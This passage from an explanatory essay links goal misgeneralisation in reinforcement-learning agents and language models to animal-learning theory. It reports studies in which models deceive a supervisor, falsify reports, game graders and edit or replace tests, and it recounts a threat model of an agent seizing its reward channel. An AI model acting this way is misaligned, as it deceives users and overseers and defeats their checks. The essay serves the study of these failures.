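If sand and grass are equally common, the first agent's 53.6% comes from going left on 99.6% of sand floors and about 8% of grass floors. It chose its direction almost entirely by the floor. Both agents had acted throughout training, but neither could move the pill or change the floor. The second agent learned to follow the pill because its designers had varied the pill's position and the floor independently.

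In other games, the agent's experience does contain evidence against the proxy. The keys-and-chests agent received reward only for opening chests, not for picking up keys. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent earns reward by eating apples and loses it when monsters attack. The agent can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so shields stayed useful throughout. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had time to experience the game without monsters, and they learned to stop seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

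An agent can separate two confounded goals through its own actions only if those actions can create a situation in which the goals require different behaviour. The agents trained on short episodes had little chance to destroy all the monsters and then learn what to do next. An agent also needs a reason to create such a situation, and one that already earns nearly the maximum reward has little incentive to try anything else.

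Feedback after training may not help either. In another experiment described by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a bot that accompanied it in training always showed the correct order. The researchers then substituted a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its penalties, and it could have left the bot and tried other spheres. But the bot had never been wrong in training, so the agent had no experience of being penalised for following it.

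The same problem can occur outside games and without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about arithmetic. Each contained an expression with two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

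Gopher's instructions were to give the answer once it had all the values. But the examples in its prompt fitted two goals equally well: asking only for missing values, and always asking at least one question. One example without unknowns would have distinguished these goals, but Gopher could choose only what to ask the user, not the examples it was given.

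## How the order of training tasks shapes an agent's goals

Many of the agents in Brown and Young's experiments, published in May 2026, learned one goal and then trained on a second goal that shared a feature with the first. This makes the experiments closer to Kamin's blocking design than CoinRun is.

### The agents and their choices

Each agent moved through randomly generated mazes on an 8 × 8 grid and had to reach a goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The goal stayed the same throughout a training stage, so an agent trained on a red cross could succeed by looking for red things or for crosses. The agent and the object started in random squares, so the agent could not use location as a proxy for the goal. Some agents trained for one stage, while others continued with a second goal, starting from the weights they already had. Some stages also included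 a distractor, an object other than the goal.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached, if either. They added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They tested 298 agents on every pair.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

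1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means the agent is ten times as likely to reach the higher-scoring object as the other. Brown and Young treated reaching neither object as a third competitor with a score of 0, so a negative score means the agent would reach nothing more often than that object. To check the scores, they fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were right about 90% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, since a single number per object could not describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

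### What the agents came to value

Salient features had the most influence on what agents pursued. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. How much an agent valued red depended on the shape paired with it, as in overshadowing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black had the least influence of any trained colour or shape. The maze walls were also black, so the colour was little help in finding the goal.

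In the yellow-gem maze, by contrast, the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues seemed to follow colour. The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect which feature is salient. Brown and Young's agents received every object at 16 × 16 pixels, so none was hard to see, and the objects' red, green and blue each used a single colour channel. Backgrounds also matter. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced textured backgrounds with plain black ones, their results for red and green lines became much more alike. Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their type of network, which processes images with small filters that slide across them, but the earlier agents had networks of the same general type, so that can't be the whole explanation.

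Agents often kept the values they learned in the first stage after training on the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained on the cross alone. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents trained without distractors. They compared agents that had trained on a feature only in the first stage with agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place. The feature's score was much higher in the agents that had trained on it.

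Agents that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but they valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. On average, when two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature in the second goal gained less than it did when the goals had nothing in common. This result most resembles blocking. The training curves suggest that it happens because an agent that already reaches red crosses by looking for red has little left to learn about crosses. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop at all, because the agent already pursued objects with a feature of the new goal.

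### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young built a small model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. In a maze with one object, the agent reaches it with probability

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training adjusts the values to increase

J = Π + τ h(Π)

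The term h(Π) is the entropy of the choice, which is greatest when Π is one half, so τ sets how strongly this term pushes the model away from certainty. The derivative of J with respect to Π is 1 − τv, so the goal's value v rises until it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a target value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

A matrix fitted to the agents' choices determines how colour and shape share the increase. These are its entries for three features:

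| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | 0.352 | −0.414 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | 3.500 | −0.792 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.792 | 8.882 |

The diagonal entries act as saliences. The others describe how training on one feature changes the value of another. Training on diamonds, for example, makes crosses slightly less attractive. For a goal with colour c and shape s, a full stage of training changes the value of any feature i to

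new V_i = old V_i + (K_ic + K_is) / N × (1/τ − old value of the goal)

where K is the matrix and N = K_cc + K_ss + 2K_cs. If the entries off the diagonal were zero, this would be the formula given earlier for where the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles with confounded cues, with 1/τ in place of λ. Each stage moves the values just far enough for the current goal to reach the target, and whatever the agent already values counts towards it.

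Suppose that all values start at zero and the agent trains on a red diamond.

1. N is 4.516 + 3.500 + 2 × 0.352 = 8.720, and the whole 1.433 remains to be learned.
2. Red gains (4.516 + 0.352) / 8.720 × 1.433 = 0.80, and diamond gains 0.63. Cross falls to −0.20.
3. The goal now changes to a red cross, which already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Only 0.83 remains to be learned.
4. N for the red cross is 12.570. Cross gains (8.882 − 0.414) / 12.570 × 0.83 = 0.56 and ends at 0.36, while red rises to 1.07.

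The table compares this with other training histories.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Training on a red diamond before a red cross cuts the value that cross reaches from 0.97 to 0.36. Most of this drop comes from the shared colour, because cross still reaches 0.93 when the earlier diamond is blue. Diamond keeps most of its value through the second stage because no diamonds appear in it. The model predicts that an agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross will pick a diamond over a cross of the same colour 56% of the time, even though it trained on the cross most recently. An agent trained only on the red cross would pick the cross 73% of the time.

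The example leaves out Brown and Young's fitted starting point, which is slightly negative. Including it makes the contrast larger. Cross is then at 0.28 after both stages and 1.63 after the red cross alone.

When a distractor is present, choosing it reduces the training objective, so the model lowers the value of the distractor's features as well as raising the value of the goal's. If blue diamonds had appeared as distractors in the second stage, the agent's earlier preference for them would have reduced the objective.

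### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared their model with versions that left out parts of it. The loss measures the distance between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two stages.

| Version of the model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
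|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

An agent's history clearly matters, because using only the last goal makes the predictions much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker. Across all agents, ignoring order barely worsens the predictions, partly because agents with a single training stage have no order to ignore. The gap is wider in the last column, but still modest.

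The matrix helps explain why. If an agent trained on red diamonds and red crosses at the same time until both reached the target, the model would assign cross 0.48, not far from the 0.36 it reaches when the red diamond comes first. Red gains from both goals, which leaves less for either shape. Much of what looks like blocking is therefore competition that would occur in any order. The clearest evidence that order matters comes from the agents themselves. When two goals shared a feature, swapping the stages often changed the final preferences, and agents were much less likely to value crosses that came second. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

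They used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages, and trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that many agents have equivalent histories with the colours and shapes exchanged, so averaging over them serves a similar purpose to repeating runs. That is reasonable for the averages, but less reassuring for individual examples such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds, given how much Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied with the seed alone. The model also only adds the values of colour and shape, so it couldn't represent an agent that wanted red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general.

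### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Early training can also affect later learning by making the network harder to train. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They took an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run and updated it 100,000 times on its first 100 observations. It failed to recover even after almost a million new ones. In another experiment, an agent updated nine times per step performed badly, but a fresh network learned quickly from the data the agent had collected, which showed that the problem was in the original network rather than the data. Periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience improved performance on several benchmarks.

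This kind of primacy bias does not fit Brown and Young's agents well. Their training algorithm, PPO, discards each batch of experience after a few passes, so it could not keep retraining the agents on data from the first stage.

A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to learn anything new, which differs from forgetting what it has learned. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) showed that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks can end up learning no better than a shallow network. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found the problem in agents trained with PPO to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes that changed between rounds. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with fresh weights, even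 when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. The decline was associated with larger weights and more "dead" units, which no longer respond to any input.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so having only two stages doesn't rule it out.

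The pattern of preferences is better evidence that features compete. A network that had lost plasticity, and so had become generally worse at learning, should learn less about a new feature such as crosses whatever its first goal was. Brown and Young's agents learned much less about a new feature when the two goals had their other feature in common than when they had none in common. Their performance also recovered quickly after the goal changed. Both results favour competition over loss of plasticity as the explanation, although some loss of plasticity could add to the effect.

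Another version of the primacy hypothesis is harder to distinguish from blocking. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the earliest explanation of plasticity loss was that networks reuse poor features they learned early in training. Researchers have since moved towards causes they can measure, such as dead units and growing weights. But the older explanation and blocking account equally well for an agent that reuses its red detector when the goal becomes a red cross. Resetting part of the network between stages would not distinguish them, because it could both restore the agent's ability to learn and remove its preference for red.

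### Language models trained in stages

Developers typically pretrain a language model on a large body of text, sometimes "midtrain" it on selected documents, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. If Brown and Young's results carried over to these models, an early stage could determine what a model learns from later examples that fit more than one value.

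Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the closest parallel in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on documents describing how the model should behave. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing those preferences, and each generalised according to the value in its own documents. The fine-tuning data were confounded because they fitted both values, and the earlier training determined which value guided each model's generalisation. But the documents stated the reasons outright, so the models may have learned an explanation, as Lampinen's agents did, and not just favoured one feature because they learned it first.

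Early training does not always have a lasting effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the data, reduced the share of harmful choices on test questions from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. However, a model given documents about badly behaved AI ended up making fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of misaligned documents tended to disappear after training for reasoning, and that the effects of midtraining did not carry over to more realistic tests.

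An early preference seems more likely to survive if later training gives no reason to change it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely set a model's stance on topics such as immigration, and that later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed it. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed almost the same values. When the study used a dataset built so that these values differed, later training did change the model's stance. The stance's persistence under the standard datasets resembles the case of the diamond, which kept its value because no diamonds appeared in the second stage, and it doesn't require a loss of plasticity.

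The training method matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions, then trained each copy again on a range of mixtures. Further fine-tuning on example answers removed the original leaning if the new mixture was roughly balanced. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the models close to their original leaning, unless most of the new data favoured the other party. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some models could not reach a balance with any mixture. GRPO compares several of the model's own answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that the training signal is weaker when most of those answers agree. A model with a strong leaning may therefore rarely produce the answers that would correct it.

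Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find one close to the original policy, while fine-tuning on examples can end up far from it. This resembles the "just far enough" updates in Brown and Young's model, though it concerns how close whole policies are rather than the values of particular features.

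Loss of plasticity also occurs in language models, but it may be too slow to explain results like these. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 40 billion tokens per cycle, and tested how efficiently they could then learn Vietnamese. A model with 5 million parameters began to get worse at this after the first cycle, and one with 83 million only after the seventh. The largest model had 314 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, which also train on far more text.

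A direct test would train a language model on the same two stages in both orders. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes this for tasks that pair an assigned goal with a rule of conduct. In one theory the paper considers, a learner accumulates evidence, and reversing a disposition takes about as many contrary observations as forming it did. In Brown and Young's model, by contrast, further training on a goal changes nothing once the goal has reached its target value. Varying the length of the first stage as well as the order would help show which account is more accurate.

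## What language models learn about the source of their reward

An agent that learned causes, and not just correlations, should be less likely to pursue the wrong feature. Given a few levels that separate the coin from the wall, it would work out that only the coin matters. But there is another step between the coin and the reward. When developers train a language model, a grader (a program or another model) scores each answer, and the training algorithm uses only that score. The grader's judgement is therefore a more immediate cause of reward than the quality of the answer. A learner that correctly identified the cause of its reward might aim for a high score from the grader instead of trying to do the task well.

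### Two views of reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made an argument of this kind in 2022. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. It will find that the second hypothesis is correct, because the reward comes through the camera. An agent that plans ahead to get reward then has a reason to take control of the camera and keep people away from it.

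Moving the coin in some levels corrects an agent that runs to the wall. Designers can't use this method to separate the task from the grader's approval, because when the two conflict, the reward always follows the grader's approval. Suppose that most of a model's rewarded answers both do the task and satisfy the grader, but the grader sometimes approves a bad answer. If we treat these two properties as cues in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, reward follows both cues together and also "satisfies the grader" alone. The only associative strengths that leave no prediction error are 1 for satisfying the grader and 0 for doing the task, so the grader's mistakes strengthen the proxy of satisfying the grader. If the grader never makes a mistake, the two cues are perfectly confounded.

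Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems need not aim at reward. Reward changes a network's weights to strengthen the computations that led to it, and those computations may not refer to reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI that has learned from reward to grab trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view, a rule that refers to trash rather than reward. On this view, an agent would learn to hold paper in front of the camera only if it did so during training and received reward for it.

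The two arguments assume different kinds of learner. Cohen and colleagues' agent works out the consequences of its actions, while the trash-grabbing AI is closer to Thorndike's cats, which repeated whatever had worked. Language models don't fit either description neatly. They can learn from their training text that graders exist and what graders tend to check, so a model can predict whether an answer will satisfy the grader before giving it. If a model does this occasionally and those answers score well, Turner's mechanism will strengthen its habit of reasoning about the grader. We can't infer from either argument how often this happens.

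### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The experiments used four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned graders in about 30% of their written reasoning. One checkpoint was asked for an odd number but could also see a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

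Such reasoning suggests that beliefs about graders influence behaviour, but it shows only that thoughts about graders accompany certain actions. A model might mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. To find out whether the belief affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

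Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that presented false claims as facts. They used training rather than prompting because a capable model might disbelieve claims in its prompt or recognise a test. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

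Their first version of the method failed. They taught models that a single party preferred a certain coding style, and the models assumed that other parties wanted it too. A model that wanted to please users might therefore adopt the grader's style because it had inferred that users liked it. The final version put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style f while users preferred the opposite style, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

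grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f

The researchers usually calculated the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. Suppose that believing the grader prefers f adds g to the log-odds of f, that believing users prefer f adds u, and that the opposite beliefs subtract the same amounts. The first copy's log-odds are b + g − u, where b is the starting level, and the second copy's are b − g + u. The gap is 2(g − u), so the starting level cancels, as does any general tendency of the documents to make the model think about f. But a gap of zero could mean either that neither party's preferences affect the log-odds or that both affect them equally.

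Each pair of styles was a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks around text. The documents described the preferences of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. With three pairs of styles, six pairs of parties and two ways to match styles to parties, each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints were probably not just responding more to everything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less consistent on some of the other tasks.

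Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
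|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An honesty test could therefore mislead if the model behaved well because it expected the test to reward honesty. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying reports to a regulator.

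This is the same kind of evidence that Déletang and colleagues obtained by moving the pill independently of the floor. Højmark and colleagues chose each copy's beliefs, so the gap reflects how those beliefs affect behaviour. The main doubt is whether the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Training on about 20 million tokens could alter a model in other ways, much as lowering the air pressure would change both the barometer reading and the weather. The experimenters did not compare the copies with the original models on many unrelated tasks. But a side effect could explain the trend across checkpoints only if it affected later checkpoints differently.

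They also checked whether the measure could detect a known preference. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. On the three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training.

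Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests used to grade them. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The cheats were not described in the documents, so learning to cheat had made both models more responsive to beliefs about the grader.

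### Credit for whatever accompanies reward

Højmark and colleagues' results show a change during training but don't explain it. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can make a trait more common without rewarding it, because the trait tends to occur in answers that earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They introduce it with an experiment that began in 1959, in which Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

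They describe the change with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 for natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

- T is the average level of the trait across the model's answers.
- s is the amount of the trait in a particular answer.
- ω is the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before.
- Δs is the change in an answer's own trait score, which is zero for anything visible in the text, because the same text always has the same score.

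For a visible trait, only the covariance remains. Suppose that half of a model's answers are good, and that jokes appear in 30% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, so T, the overall rate of jokes, is 20%. A training step makes each good answer 1.2 times as likely and each bad one 0.8 times as likely. The new rate of jokes is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. The rate rises even though nobody rewarded the jokes and they didn't make any answer better. If training only changed the proportions of good and bad answers, the rate could never exceed 30%. A network could pass this limit, because adjusting its weights to make one joke more likely may make others more likely too.

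Soubki and colleagues first tested the effect in an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality score determined the chance of reward, which the trait did not affect. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively.

They then trained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. After 100 updates, they gave the models wrong suggestions and measured how far the models followed them. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models whose training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, were hardly affected by the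 wrong suggestions.

In the second experiment, unlike the first, the model's habit of following suggestions helped to cause its reward. The suggestions were right 90% of the time, so following them was a good way for a weak model to earn reward. The model had learned a shortcut, which could also count as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition if the model was able to do the arithmetic, since the reward was correct throughout.

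The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, including changes in activity patterns inside a second model. But the equation is true by algebra, so the match mainly shows that the researchers estimated its terms well. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened rather than to forecast a whole training run.

Forecasts may still be possible. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the best predictions of how a behaviour would change in reinforcement learning combined two things: how common it was beforehand and how much advantage it had under the reward. The report's equation for the reward itself is

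dR/dt = κη × σ_R

where κη is a constant for the training recipe and σ_R is the spread of rewards among different answers to the same prompt. After the developers fitted the constant to a single run, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Reward stops rising when all the answers to a prompt score the same. Learning under the Rescorla-Wagner rule levels off in a similar way.

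In April 2026, for example, OpenAI explained that its models kept mentioning goblins because training had reinforced an incidental feature of their answers. A habit of thinking about the grader could spread in the same way without appearing in the final answer, which would make it harder to notice than the goblins.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model trained on a single task can learn tricks that work only on that task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

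A simpler model, in *Physics of RL*, shows why this could happen. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, s is the average reward when the model does it, and l is the average reward when the model relies on skills specific to the task. If training follows the gradient of R, it pushes the log-odds of reward-seeking up at the rate p(1 − p)(s − l), and the log-odds of success through the specific skill at the rate (1 − p) × l(1 − l).

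1. Suppose that p is 0.01, s is 0.5 and l is 0.1. The push towards reward-seeking is 0.004 and the push towards the specific skill is 0.089, about 22 times as strong.
2. With only one task, the specific skill therefore improves quickly. As l approaches s, the advantage of reward-seeking disappears and so does the push towards it.
3. Now divide the same amount of training among 100 tasks. Suppose that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to the others, while the specific skills don't carry over at all.
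4. Each specific skill gets a hundredth of the training, so its push falls to about 0.0009. Reward-seeking still benefits from all of the training, and its push stays at 0.004.

Reward-seeking now has time to become common before the specific skills make it unnecessary. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be for this to happen.

The second step is a form of cue competition, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule produces a similar effect. Suppose cue X appears on every trial alongside one of N other cues, and the outcome always follows. If the cues are equally salient, X gains as much strength on each trial as the cue beside it, so its strength always equals the sum of the others' strengths. Learning stops when the strengths of X and any one partner add up to 1, which happens when X reaches N/(N + 1). With one partner, X ends at 0.5, and with nine it ends at 0.9, leaving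 0.1 for each partner. A strategy that helps in every setting has the same advantage over one that helps in only one.

*Physics of RL* says its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and ignores the possibility that better specific skills also help a reward-seeker. It also acknowledges that reward-seeking may never develop, since a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation.

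Doing what the user wants carries over between tasks as well as reward-seeking does, and it earns the same reward whenever the grader judges correctly. Varied training may therefore favour reward-seeking over narrow tricks without favouring it over the intended goal. Grading mistakes would favour reward-seeking, because only a model that seeks reward gains from them.

### Graders that have learned the wrong feature

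Many graders are themselves neural networks. To train a reward model, developers show it pairs of answers along with people's choices between them, and it learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. In the usual method, if the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The error on each pair of answers is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. Any feature that distinguishes the chosen answer gains weight from this error, so features compete for credit as they do in other classifiers. Length is one candidate, because thorough answers are often longer. Agreement with the user is another, because people may like hearing that they are right. Both are easier for a network to detect than correctness.

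Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, and the reward model is linear. If length differs by 3 units and quality by 1, length will account for 90% of the difference in scores, just as feature A did in the earlier example. The reward model predicts people's choices perfectly on pairs like these. But when developers use it to train a language model, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers, even though padding breaks the correlation between length and quality that the reward model relied on.

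This combines two failures that are usually separate. The reward model has generalised from a spurious feature, although its training labels were correct. The language model is then trained on incorrect rewards, which Shah and colleagues would call specification gaming.

A language model can also learn about such biases from text. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Marks and others trained a model on documents about what reward models prefer and found that it began to act in line with those preferences. A reward-seeker could therefore exploit a bias it had encountered only in text, whereas a model shaped only by reinforcement would first have to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance.

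*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested flawed graders directly, using four games with different loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, for instance by copying text to score better on an automatic measure, overstating their confidence that an answer was correct, or changing a score they had access to. Performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so developers who tracked only that performance would have missed the problem. In several cases, habits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned from another model's answers.

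### Limits to how far it spreads

The exploits in these games carried over to other situations only in limited ways. Other researchers found something similar when they trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned many ways to cheat. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. Both also cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, especially coding tasks and those where it was easy to guess what earned a high score.

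Beyond such tasks, the training changed the models very little. They did not become more willing to sabotage work or help malicious users, and their answers to questions about their character stayed much the same. On a maze task, they could have searched the files for the rule that determined their reward and exploited it, but they rarely looked. They seemed to have learned a collection of tricks, with only a weak tendency to seek reward in general. This fits Turner's account better than Cohen and colleagues', although longer training or more varied tasks might have produced a different result.

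These findings can be consistent with the large grader gap in Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model, because Højmark and colleagues' documents described the grader's preferences to that model, so it didn't have to discover them. A model may readily follow a grader's known preferences and still do little to discover unknown ones. In that case, its behaviour would depend heavily on how obvious the grading is.

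The o3 results come from a single training run, and the first attempt to repeat them on another model found no increase in reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Olmo's training may not have increased reward-seeking, or the new documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could have either explanation.

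## When good performance under change requires a causal model

A system that games its grader may understand its situation very well. The fault is in its goal, so better causal knowledge would not necessarily correct it. But causal knowledge does matter for coping with change. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture and training.

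### Regret and local interventions

Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy in the same environment:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is the utility, a number that scores the result, and E[U] is its average. An optimal agent has a regret of 0. (One training method in the next section tries to keep regret low in the worst case.)

Low regret in a single environment is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because an agent can make good decisions there using only a reliable correlation. The theorem therefore concerns regret after interventions.

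A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that depends only on that value, v → f(v). Forcing a barometer to read "low" and moving a coin three squares to the left are both examples. Lowering the reading only on stormy days is not local, because the rule depends on the weather. Richens and Everitt use local interventions because these make sense whatever the causal structure is. A non-local rule that made storms depend on the reading, for example, would create a circle if the reading already depended on storms.

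Interventions can also be mixed, with one happening with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. For example, adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of many small shifts. The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including interventions that hide some of the agent's inputs.

### Reading a causal model from decisions

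The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with two hidden binary variables. The same method works for air pressure and storms.

Suppose a sailor must sail or stay in port. Sailing is worth 1 in calm weather and −1 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0. The sailor has no instruments, but knows which interventions are in force and always makes the best decision. An observer who knows these utilities wants to find p, the probability of a storm when the pressure does not drop.

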